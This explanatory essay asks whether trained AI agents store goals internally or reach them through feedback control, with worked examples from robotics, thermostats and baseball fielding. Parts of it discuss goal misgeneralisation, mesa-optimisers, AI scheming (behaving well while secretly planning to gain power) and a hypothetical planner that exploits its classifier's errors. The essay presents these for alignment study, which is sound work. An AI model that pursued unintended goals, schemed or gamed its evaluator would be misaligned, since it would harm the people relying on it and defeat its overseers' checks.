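# Stored goals or feedback control: how trained agents pursue goals and what happens to those goals in new settings

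## What does it mean for a trained agent to pursue a goal?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that works through a task on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results. People usually describe such systems by their goals, saying for example that the robot is heading for the charger or that the program is after the coin. These descriptions often predict behaviour well, but they don't explain what inside the system produces it. One account is that the agent contains something that specifies the target and guides its actions. Another is that the agent reaches the target by repeatedly observing where it is and correcting its course, which doesn't require an internal record of the destination. The two accounts can give different predictions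 about how the same agent will behave outside the conditions it was trained in.

### Policy, reward and training

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes how an agent interacts with its environment as a cycle. The agent keeps an internal state, zₜ, which summarizes what it has observed so far. The policy π maps that state to an action, aₜ = π(zₜ). The environment then produces a new observation, oₜ₊₁, which the agent uses to update its internal state before it acts again.

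Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a policy by reward. The designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, such as ten for reaching the coin and zero for everything else. The agent then plays through the task many times while a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the policy's expected total reward over a full run. The policy is whatever computation this process produces, and nobody writes a goal into the network. Developers usually build language model agents by first training a network to predict text and then refining it by reinforcement learning, often with rewards from a second model trained on human judgements.

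The word "feedback" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The training signal is the reward or correction that changes the network's weights during training. Run-time feedback is the use of new observations, while the agent acts, to correct deviations from a target. It changes the agent's next action but not its weights. After engineers end training and freeze the network, there is no more training signal, but a robot whose cameras still work can use run-time feedback to detect that it has drifted left and steer right.

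Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains how reward shapes a network during training. If designers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens the routines in the network that recognised the rubbish, sought it out and put it away. Reward helps cause the network's structure, but this does not imply that the trained network represents reward or aims at it. Turner also predicts that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. This is a stronger, empirical claim, and the distinction between training signal and run-time feedback does not depend on it.

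But the same reward can both train an agent and give it feedback as it acts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. Visiting a wrong sphere brought a negative reward, and the agent could observe its past rewards, so it could have used them to change course. During training, a partner bot showed the agent the correct order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept collecting negative rewards without using them to correct its behaviour.

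Some agents also keep learning while in use, so their weights change as they act. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume for simplicity that training ends before deployment begins. This makes it much easier to tell which changes in behaviour come from learning and which come from run-time feedback.

### Where the target sits, and what keeps the agent on it

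Whether a policy has a stored goal and whether it uses current observations to correct its course are separate questions. A policy can have both properties, either one alone, or neither. From here on, a "stored goal" means an internal state that specifies a target, influences action because it specifies that target, and would redirect the agent if someone changed it. Engineers describe the use of observations with the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop." *Physical AI* (2026) defines an open-loop controller as one that chooses its inputs without measuring the controlled outcome during execution. A closed-loop controller uses observations to revise what it does.

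| | Observations correct the course | Observations do not correct the course |
|---|---|---|
| **An internal state specifies the target** | A thermostat with a dial | A route computed once and followed blindly |
| **No internal state specifies the target** | A vehicle wired to turn towards light | A replayed sequence of movements |

When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, the device compares its sensor reading with that setting and switches the heating on or off. The setting is a stored goal in a simple sense, because changing it to 17 makes the same machine hold a different temperature. The sensing and switching bring the room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window.

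Suppose a delivery robot receives a map and a destination, computes a list of motor commands, and executes them at preset times with its cameras off. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write this kind of open-loop control as u*(t) = ℓ(x(t₀), t). The command u* at time t depends only on t and the robot's starting state, x(t₀). The robot has a target that determined every command, but if a wheel slips in the first metre, the robot makes all its later turns in the wrong place. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a precomputed input stays the same when a disturbance pushes the robot off its plan, and so does nothing to bring it back. Changing the stored destination halfway through would also have no effect unless the robot computed a new route.

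A machine can also steer towards something without storing any record of it. In the 1980s the cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a vehicle with two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back. Each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side when it detects more light. A lamp to the left excites the left sensor more strongly, so the right wheel spins faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. If someone carries the lamp across the room, the vehicle follows. It has no dial for setting a target, so to make it turn away from the light, someone would have to connect each sensor to the wheel on its own side.

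If the wiring counted as a stored goal just because rewiring changes where the vehicle goes, then any mechanism with a reliable effect would store a goal, even a bottle cap that keeps water in, and the question would no longer distinguish one mechanism from another. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes systems by whether a distinct part represents the target. Real thermostats explicitly represent the temperature they aim for. In a feedback system with many sensors and actuators, the connection between what it senses and how it corrects can be so intricate that no single part represents the target. Demski gives plants as an example.

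The last combination is a factory arm that replays recorded movements and makes the welding movements even when the part is missing. Trained networks can behave in much the same way. According to Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, when the training environment is not varied enough, reinforcement learning algorithms tend to memorise simple action sequences that work there and fail elsewhere. In its training environment, such an agent would look as purposeful as one that steers.

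Real machines seldom fit only one cell of the table. *Physical AI* treats open-loop and closed-loop control as the ends of a spectrum, since a controller can predict the forces a movement needs and use feedback to correct errors in the prediction. Gammelli and colleagues describe a quadrotor drone whose planner computes a trajectory about ten times a second and whose flight controller tracks that trajectory at around 200 times a second. For the flight controller, the trajectory is a stored target, and run-time feedback keeps the drone on it, while the planner uses its own observations to revise the trajectory. Demski's chess program combines the two in another way, since it must respond to each position as the game unfolds and finds each response by searching through many possible moves. Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* makes a similar point with a rocket that repeatedly checks and adjusts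 its course, but only after a target has been selected.

So the stored-goal account and the feedback account can both be true of one agent. For any particular agent, the remaining dispute is about where the target is located and what keeps behaviour on it. An engineer can settle this for a thermostat by opening the case, but for a trained agent it depends on how much structure the designers imposed. Murphy's diagram of a generic agent contains an explicit internal goal, which the policy uses and which the agent also uses to compute its own reward. Designers can build such an agent, but most reinforcement learning does not require an explicit internal goal.

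PlaNet, an agent that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use as an illustration, has some of this structure. It has three learned parts: an estimate of the current state, a model that predicts what follows from an action, and a model that predicts reward. At each step it generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results with the reward model. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, Ngo and colleagues would call that representation a goal and say that PlaNet plans towards it. They concede that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned, but a researcher would know to look for a goal in the reward model. A policy that consists of one undivided network has no separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question how far such networks plan towards goals of their own.

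### When conditions change

The answer matters most after a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) notes that agents often behave unpredictably under such a shift, and that more varied training can help but may be costly. Researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent becomes incompetent. It gets stuck or flails, and its behaviour does not coherently serve any goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training signal was correct. In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

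The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues has failed in both ways. When the researchers flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it the misleading partner, it easily crossed a landscape full of obstacles to follow the bot. This second failure was worse, because following the bot earned a large negative reward, whereas an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

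In goal misgeneralisation the training signal is correct, unlike in the more familiar problem where designers reward the wrong thing and get it. In the sphere task, the designers rewarded only visits in the right order. But because a reliable partner was always present, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" required the same movements. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the harmful kind of shift as one from training, where most situations do not distinguish the intended goal from some substitute, to deployment, where most situations do.

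In practice the two failures can overlap. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) points out that outside the laboratory a wrong goal may itself lead to incompetence. For instance, an agent that heads for the wrong place may arrive somewhere it does not know how to handle. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only behaviour that amounts to performing some other task well. It does not require an internal representation of a goal, so a network with a stored goal could meet it, and so could one that works like Braitenberg's vehicle. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes explicit that ascribing a goal based on behaviour shows how well a formal model fits the system, but does not by itself establish what the system contains.

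Behaviour in training is not enough to determine how an agent pursues a goal, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour there. In the framework of Shah and colleagues, two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

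Two robots could learn different ways to reach a charger in the north-east corner of a room, where a lamp always hangs above it. One stores the corner's coordinates and steers to them, while the other turns towards the light. Throughout training they take the same paths and earn the same rewards, so a record of their training runs, however long, would not show which robot was which. If someone then moves the lamp but leaves the charger, the light-seeking robot stops under the lamp and fails to recharge, while the other reaches the charger. If someone moves the lamp and the charger together, the robot with the stored coordinates goes to an empty corner, so neither design is safer in general.

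The two robots also need different remedies. New coordinates would redirect the one that stores them, but the other has no coordinates to change, so it needs different wiring or more training. Fixing one kind of failure can also make another worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Better predictions about the world would probably make it less prone to capability failures. But if its reward model is systematically biased, those better predictions could worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

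## What would count as a goal stored in a network?

One of the two charger robots stores the corner's coordinates, and the other turns towards the lamp. To tell them apart before anyone moves the lamp, an engineer has to look inside their networks, where nothing is labelled. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers should also look for internal states behind what language models write. Training teaches these models to mimic human behaviour, so text that looks like the pursuit of a goal is weak evidence that the model has one. An engineer could use four tests to check whether an internal state is a stored goal.

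### Four tests

The engineer can first check whether the network holds the information at all. She trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as the charger's position, from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs). Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, so they can find only information that the network holds in a fairly simple form. If the probe still predicts correctly in rooms it was not trained on, the activations carry the charger's position.

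According to *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, a successful linear probe shows that information is present in a format the system could use, but not that the information affects behaviour. A probe might well succeed on the light-seeking robot even if the robot's later layers respond only to the lamp. The camera captures the whole room, so the early layers may carry enough information about the walls for a probe to locate the north-east corner. The probe might also infer the corner's position from the lamp's direction, since the lamp and the corner always coincide in training.

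An experiment in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that how easily an agent's internal states can be read can be a poor guide to how much the agent uses them. The researchers disturbed parts of their simulated agents as they acted. Some disturbances made behaviour worse without making the internal states any harder to read. A damaged policy can even become more predictable from its internal state, because it now fails in one stereotyped way.

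To find out whether the network uses the information, the engineer has to change it while the robot runs. She overwrites the activations that carry the charger's position with the values they would have if the charger stood in the south-west corner, leaves everything else alone, and watches where the robot goes. If it drives to the north-east as before, the network carried the information without using it. She should also write down beforehand what she expects to see, because almost any large disturbance changes what a network does, and a robot that spins on the spot after the edit shows only that she broke something.

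Many internal states that pass this second test are still not goals. One is the robot's estimate of its own position. If the engineer sets this estimate two metres west of the robot's true position, the robot will stop two metres east of its target, as she predicted. Someone who saw only the result might think she had moved the goal, although she had changed only a belief about location. Similarly, a network can store the position of a table and use it to steer around the table without ever heading for it.

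So the third test is whether the state acts as a target or only as a fact about the world. One way to tell is to see what changes when the state and the world disagree. If the robot's position estimate is wrong, new camera images should correct it, but if the robot is away from its target, the wheels should move the robot while the target stays the same. PlaNet, the example from Ngo and colleagues, separates the two kinds of information by design. Its transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts what follows from an action, and its reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in a given state. Corrupting the transition model would make PlaNet plan bad routes to the same outcomes, while replacing the reward model would make it plan good routes to different outcomes.

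How long a state lasts can also help show whether it stores a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* borrows a requirement from Cohen and Levesque's 1990 work on intention. An agent must keep a goal while pursuing it and drop it after achieving it or finding it impossible. A state that marks the charger as the target should therefore last through detours and fade once the robot has docked, while a record of the charger's location need not fade. This test works only for goals that an agent can finish. A thermostat's setting, for example, stays the same after the room reaches 20 degrees.

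*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a related method from animal psychology called reward devaluation, in which experimenters make a previously rewarding outcome stop being rewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old place after very little training, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, they attribute its behaviour to habit. The method is good at detecting blind repetition, but a rat that followed the smell of water would also pass, much as Braitenberg's vehicle follows its lamp, so passing doesn't show that anything is stored.

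The last test is whether an agent can use its existing skills to pursue a new target when someone replaces the old one. Imagine a robot that has only ever driven to the north-east corner of a room. Its network holds coordinates that act as a target, so if an engineer shifts them by ten centimetres, the robot stops ten centimetres away from the corner. But if she enters the coordinates of the south-west corner, the robot drives into the furniture, because it learned to steer only along routes to the north-east. The robot has a target, but its skills are fitted to that target. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes a standard that this robot would fail. It calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if someone can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal, where the goal takes up a fairly compact part of the mechanism and the process works in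 a broad range of environments. Networks can meet this standard to different degrees, so it makes sense to report how far the target moved in a replacement experiment and how well the agent still performed.

### What the main proposals require

Even a thermostat's setting passes all four tests. Most researchers who worry about the goals of AI systems have something more elaborate in mind.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the most demanding proposal. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition a training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches through possible network weights. If the network it finds also runs a search of its own, that network is called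 a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is called its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever the training algorithm happened to find that scored well on the training objective, which is the one programmers choose.

They illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Its designers reward it according to

- O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, and 0 otherwise.

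In the training mazes this gives the same scores as

- O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, and 0 otherwise.

If someone then paints the doors blue and adds red objects that are not doors, the two functions give different results. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimiser should keep pursuing whichever function it holds, because it computes its behaviour from that function. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but it may be no more informative than "behave exactly like this bottle cap".

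Search is a strong requirement, and Hubinger and colleagues are not sure it is the right one. They worry about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect this, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A policy that compares no options can still hold a target that someone could read and replace, as the thermostat does.

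Ngo and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which a policy plans towards "internally-represented goals" if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The representation can be spread through a single undivided network, as long as it plays the same role as PlaNet's reward model. They cite AlphaZero as evidence that networks can learn robust representations of outcomes. This game-playing program learned chess concepts such as "king safety", which programmers had written by hand into another chess engine's scoring function. The definition also allows one policy to have several goals, some intended and some not, which may interact in complex ways in new situations. A thermostat would not count, because the definition requires prediction.

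Richard Ngo's later essay *On Goal-Models* (2026) removes the need to score outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features, which Ngo calls "global but shallow". He proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models, which are like world models but depict the world as the agent wants it to be. He describes these as "local but deep". For example, someone who sets out to build a great cathedral has a rich sense of how its parts should fit together. The builder can keep working towards that ideal without being able to say how far a given cathedral falls short of it or which of two gambles on imperfect cathedrals is better.

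If Ngo is right, an engineer who looked only for a scoring function could miss a goal. She would need to look for a depiction of a desired state and a process that moves the agent towards it. The proposal is still too vague for her to know exactly what to measure. Ngo calls it "fairly inchoate" and says he does not know what a world-model is either.

A reader's comment on *On Goal-Models* offers a more concrete case, the decision transformer, a network that learns to predict what happens in recordings of agents, such as games of Atari. The user supplies a desired outcome, such as a win, and the network produces the actions it predicts a player who gets that outcome would take. It has no reward function, and there may be no way to use it to estimate how likely the goal is, but according to the commenter it "still does a decent job". It doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to bring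 about the outcome, because predicting what a winner would do is different from working out how to win. The target is easy to replace, but it comes from the user and not from training.

All of these accounts let an engineer ask what an agent's goal or goals are without saying when each one applies. Shard theory focuses on when each goal applies. David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, starts with the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers a built-in reward circuit, which strengthens the computations that were active shortly before. One of these computations might make the baby reach for a bright red disc in the middle of his visual field, and it becomes more likely to run whenever such a disc appears. Udell calls these contextually activated, behaviour-steering computations shards, and expects artificial networks that learn from reward to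 develop them too.

A simple shard would fail the test for a target. Udell says we can adequately think of one as a behavioural sequence set off by an observation, rather than as an intelligent planner. Larger shards combine many smaller ones, acquire richer world models, and may negotiate with each other over what the whole agent does. He gives the example of a person who turns down a prestigious law school because she fears it would make her more selfish, even though the salary would serve her other aims. Udell finds this choice mysterious on the standard view that an agent has one fixed utility function. He interprets it as several shards using their combined influence to stop another from growing. If the shards negotiated perfectly, together they would roughly resemble an agent that maximises a blended utility function.

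If an agent's targets are active at different times, editing one while it is inactive will change nothing, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that it plays no part in behaviour. She would have to repeat the intervention in the contexts that activate it. Shard theory is speculative. Udell says that it has no good account of why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and that it will probably fail, like most research programmes at this stage.

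### Selection and control, map and territory

Two other distinctions often come up in debates about goals, but neither is a reliable way to tell whether a system stores one. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski describes a selection process as one that can try any option in a given space, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, with only the final choice counting. An example is an algorithm that tests thousands of aircraft wing designs in a simulator. A control process gets only one attempt, and each action changes what it can do next, as when a missile steers towards a hot engine.

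In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth proposed a different distinction, between systems that optimise over things in the world and systems that optimise over things in a model. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. To search in the territory, they could use a balance scale to compare each rock with the reference weight, throw away any that is too heavy, and keep the heaviest so far. To search in the map, they could weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the numbers. They would then also have to go back to the pile and find the right rock.

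Wentworth thinks the map is worth making when the same information serves many tasks. With the spreadsheet, someone can later find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight, without weighing the rocks again. Searching the territory relies only on the balance, so it avoids errors in the map. For the same reason, feedback controllers often work well even when the engineer's model of the system is slightly wrong.

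Neither distinction lines up with whether a system stores a goal:

| System | Selection or control | Map or territory | Does a part of the system specify the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Control | Territory | Yes, the setting |
| Plant | Control | Territory | Not apparently |
| Missile with a stored target | Control | Mostly territory | Yes, the target's position |
| Chess program | Control, with selection inside | Map | Yes, the function that scores positions |
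| Natural selection | Selection | Territory | No |

A guided missile is the clearest example of a system that could store a goal without being an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Demski suggests that it could track its target with a simple world model and calculate its course from explicit formulas, without comparing alternatives, though he is not sure that actual missiles work this way. Such a missile would be a controller. But if its target's position is stored in memory, an engineer can read and overwrite it, redirecting the missile without damaging its steering. Natural selection is the opposite case. Huge numbers of organisms are produced and only some survive and reproduce, but nothing in the process represents what is being selected for.

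Demski's account of control can't settle whether a network stores a goal, because he says control is mostly an external notion that depends on how effective the controller is, whatever goes on inside it. He even considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system, and his chess program can be analysed in both ways.

The rock example gives the same result for Wentworth's distinction. Both procedures aim at the reference weight, and replacing it with another would redirect both. Readers of *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* also questioned how sharp the distinction is. One described a missile that flies by GPS until it is close to its target and then switches to its sensors. Another pointed out that a map is a physical object too, so the two procedures may differ only in where they store the information. For a trained network, the distinction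 is most useful as a guide to what else to look for, because a network that searches a map must contain a world model as well as a target.

### Are goals only descriptions of behaviour?

The four tests assume that there can be a fact about which target a network holds. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject a similar view they call goal realism, which holds that an AI's goal comes first and explains its behaviour. They were responding to the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme, or behave well while secretly planning to gain power, because far more possible goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. That argument counts goals and treats each one as roughly equally likely, which Belrose and Pope think makes most sense to a goal realist. They illustrate goal realism with Joe Carlsmith's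 description of a model that has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", so that changing the slot's contents immediately redirects the same engine to a new goal.

Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism. In their view a trained network has a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns in the resulting behaviour. The most general argument they give for this has the following steps:

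1. An agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in at least one possible situation. A difference in goals that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences.
2. When facts of one kind cannot change without a change in facts of another kind, philosophers say that the first kind supervenes on the second. They generally take this as a sign that the second kind is more basic.
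3. It is less clear that goals supervene on an agent's internal states, since a change in its surroundings might change its goal while its internal state stayed the same.
4. So behaviour is more basic than goals.

They concede that this is not conclusive, because someone could identify goals directly with brain states, without reference to behaviour. Belrose has also called the attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative". If it is wrong to treat all possible goals as equally likely, the counting argument fails regardless of what goals are. One can therefore accept that part of their case and still think networks store goals.

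The weak point seems to be step 2. The capacity of a car's fuel tank cannot change without changing how the car would behave on some possible journey, but that doesn't make the tank a way of classifying journeys. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives a neater example from computer science. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. A deterministic one has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, although it may need exponentially more states. Although the two agree on every possible input, there is still a fact about which kind each one is.

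Step 3 is about what goals refer to. If someone moved the coordinate-storing robot to an identical building across town, the same internal state would take it to a different charger. That is a reason to think the robot's surroundings help determine its target, but it does not show that the stored coordinates are missing or have stopped guiding the wheels.

If an engineer can overwrite one compact state and the robot then drives competently to the south-west corner, she has learned something about its mechanism that she could not have learned from its training runs. A reductionist can accept this result and still decline to call the state a goal. Their disagreement is partly about a word, but the engineer still knows which activations to overwrite, and a description of the robot's behaviour would not include that.

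Belrose and Pope's other objections are more specific, and they are stronger arguments against a clean slot for goals. They argue that a slot is inefficient. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules, and an engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is irrelevant to the current one. This is a good reason not to expect complete separation by default. Partial separation is still possible, and training on many different targets might make separation worthwhile despite the inefficiency. We need experiments to find out whether ordinary training favours stored goals.

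Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective may explain little even where it exists. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes N operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest odds. The system's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier's scores, so saying that its goal is to avoid lawsuits may explain little of what it does. If N were very large, they expect the system would choose plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning plans to blackmail the hospital's managers.

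This example is a strong reason not to guess a system's behaviour from the name of its objective, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has one. The classifier is a separate part, and if someone replaced it with one that estimated cost, the same system would choose plans that looked cheaper. The hospital system has stored the classifier exactly as training left it, including its errors. So after the engineer finds a stored target, she still has to find out what it favours in situations far from the training data.

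That can be hard to put into words, as Belrose and Pope show with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In a frog's natural surroundings, small black dots are usually flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots eat equally well, so evolution cannot have selected one aim over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner aim for evolution to select, because real representations are always fuzzy. They may be right about the frog, and the four tests would not prove them wrong. An experimenter could find the state that directs the frog's tongue, and could learn what sets it off by showing the frog flies of other colours and black pellets that are not food. This would produce a list of things the frog snaps at, which need not match any human word. The maze agent could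 be tested in the same way with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

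## How can feedback hold an agent to a goal?

A machine that stores a target, such as a room temperature or the location of a robot's charger, also needs something to turn that target into action and keep doing so when conditions change. In many machines, a feedback loop does this. A sensor measures a quantity, such as the room's temperature. The controller subtracts the measurement from the reference value, which is the value it drives the measurement toward, and the difference is the error. A heater, motor or other actuator then acts to reduce the error, and the sensor measures again.

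### Heating a room

Suppose a room's temperature T, in degrees Celsius, changes at a rate of

dT/dt = 0.1(T_out − T) + u

degrees per hour. The first term describes the heat that leaks through the walls, which is proportional to the difference between the room and the outdoor temperature, T_out. The second term, u, is the warming from the heater. The occupants want 20 degrees.

An engineer could heat a room to 20 degrees without feedback when it is 0 degrees outside. At 20 degrees the room loses 2 degrees an hour, so she fixes the heater at u = 2, which adds 2 degrees an hour, and the room settles at 20. But if the outdoor temperature falls to −10, the same heating keeps the room only 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, so it settles at 10.

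Even a room with fixed heating recovers from some disturbances, which makes fixed heating easy to mistake for control. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees, it will climb back to 20 after they close the window, because a cooler room loses less heat through its walls. The room takes about seven hours to close half the gap, and fixed heating doesn't correct for a lasting change such as a week of cold weather.

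A proportional controller makes the heating proportional to the error, for example u = 0.9(20 − T). Suppose the room starts at 10 degrees with 0 outside. The error is 10, so the heater supplies 9 degrees an hour while the walls lose 1. Six minutes later the room has reached about 10.8 degrees and the controller reduces the heating to about 8.3. The room eventually settles at 18 degrees, where heating and heat loss are both 1.8 degrees an hour. If it is −10 outside, the room settles at 17 degrees. So a ten-degree fall outdoors now lowers the room's temperature by one degree instead of ten, and after someone closes a window the room regains half the lost temperature in about 40 minutes.

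But the room never reaches 20, because at 20 the error would be zero and the heater would be off. Multiplying the error by 9.9 instead of 0.9 would bring the room to 19.8 and 19.7 degrees. In a real building, though, heat takes time to reach the sensor, and a controller that reacts so strongly to old readings can overshoot and swing back and forth. Similarly, people learning to sail often push the tiller too far, overshoot their course, and then overcorrect the other way.

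Integral action removes the remaining error by adding heating that accumulates for as long as the error lasts. The controller keeps a running total, I:

u = 0.9(20 − T) + I, where dI/dt = 0.2(20 − T).

While the room is below 20 degrees, the integral term I grows, and so does the heating. I stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room can settle only at 20. I is then 2 if it is 0 degrees outside, or 3 if it is −10. These are the settings the engineer would otherwise have had to calculate from a weather report.

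| Heating rule | Room temperature with 0 outside | Room temperature with −10 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, u = 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Proportional | 18 | 17 |
| Proportional and integral | 20 | 20 |

Two numbers in the integral controller affect what it does, the target of 20 and I, but only the target is a stored goal. Overwriting the 20 changes the temperature at which the controller holds the room, just as turning a thermostat's dial does. If someone overwrites I with 5 instead, the room overheats for some hours and then returns to 20, because the loop corrects I.

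Feedback can't make up for a heater that is too weak. If the heater can supply at most 2.5 degrees an hour, then on the −10 day the room stays at 15 while I keeps growing without adding any heat. When the weather improves, the surplus in I overheats the room until the opposite error has cancelled the surplus.

### A misleading sensor and a reversed heater

Suppose the sensor reads 5 degrees too high. The integral controller adjusts the heating until the reading is 20, when the room is actually at 15. It holds the room at 15 in mild and cold weather, and if someone brings in a small second heater, it cuts its own output until the room is back at 15. On the 0-degree day, the engineer's fixed heating would have done better, because it doesn't use the sensor.

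A candle beneath the thermostat has the same effect as a faulty sensor if it keeps the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat then stays at 20 degrees and the room at 15. Engineers call the quantity that a loop actually keeps near its reference value the controlled variable, and here it is the temperature at the sensor. In ordinary use this equals the room temperature, so, as with the two charger robots, we can tell which one the loop controls only when something like the candle makes them differ.

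In the second fault the sensor is accurate, but an electrician has connected a heat pump backwards, so it cools the room when it should heat it. With 0 outside, the proportional rule now gives

dT/dt = −0.1T − 0.9(20 − T) = 0.8(T − 22.5).

The room would stay at 22.5 degrees if it started at exactly that temperature. From 20 degrees it cools, which increases the error, and the larger error increases the cooling. The room's distance from 22.5 doubles about every 52 minutes, so the temperature falls from 20 to 17.5, 12.5, and then 2.5 in a little over two and a half hours. A room that started at 25 would overheat in the same way. The stored goal is still 20 and the loop still uses every reading, but each correction increases the error.

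With the misleading sensor, the controller competently controls the wrong quantity, which is much like goal misgeneralisation. The reversed pump causes something closer to a capability failure. Neither fault changes the stored goal of 20, so an engineer who checked only that number would miss both.

### Targets that no part of the system names

A feedback loop can also work without a stored reference value. The proportional rule u = 0.9(20 − T) is the same as u = 18 − 0.9T, so the engineer could build a heater that supplies 18 degrees an hour and add a temperature-sensitive component that reduces this by 0.9 for every degree of room temperature. The room would behave exactly as before, but no component would store the number 20 or compare a reading with a target. Twenty is only the temperature at which the two effects cancel (18 ÷ 0.9), and changing either component would change it.

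This heater is still easy to redirect, since lowering the 18 to 15.3 makes it aim for 17. In Demski's plants, the target may depend on hundreds of such constants, and no single change would move it cleanly. A shoot grows towards a window because the cells on its shaded side lengthen faster than those on the lit side, without any apparent record of where the window is. *Selection vs Control* points out that plants still achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. It adds that a trained controller of this kind might push powerfully towards a bad outcome, but not by explicitly planning to behave well until it could safely misbehave.

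People may rely on an implicit target when they catch a ball. A baseball fielder has to reach the place where a high ball will land, but people are very poor at calculating a ball's path from its speed and angle, according to research cited in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser, 1995). Wind, spin and air resistance also bend the path away from a perfect parabola.

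A simpler method is to watch how the ball appears to rise. Suppose someone hits it straight towards a fielder who is already standing where it will land, and ignore air resistance and her height. Let F be the flight time, v the ball's horizontal speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and α the angle of the ball above her horizon. After time t, the ball is at height ½gt(F − t) and its horizontal distance from her is v(F − t), so

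tan α = ½gt(F − t) / v(F − t) = gt / 2v.

The remaining flight time cancels out, so tan α rises at a constant rate. If the ball will land in front of her, the rise slows down, and if it will land behind her, the rise speeds up. So if she runs forwards when the rise slows and backwards when it speeds up, she will reach the right place without knowing g, v or F. Researchers call this rule optical acceleration cancellation.

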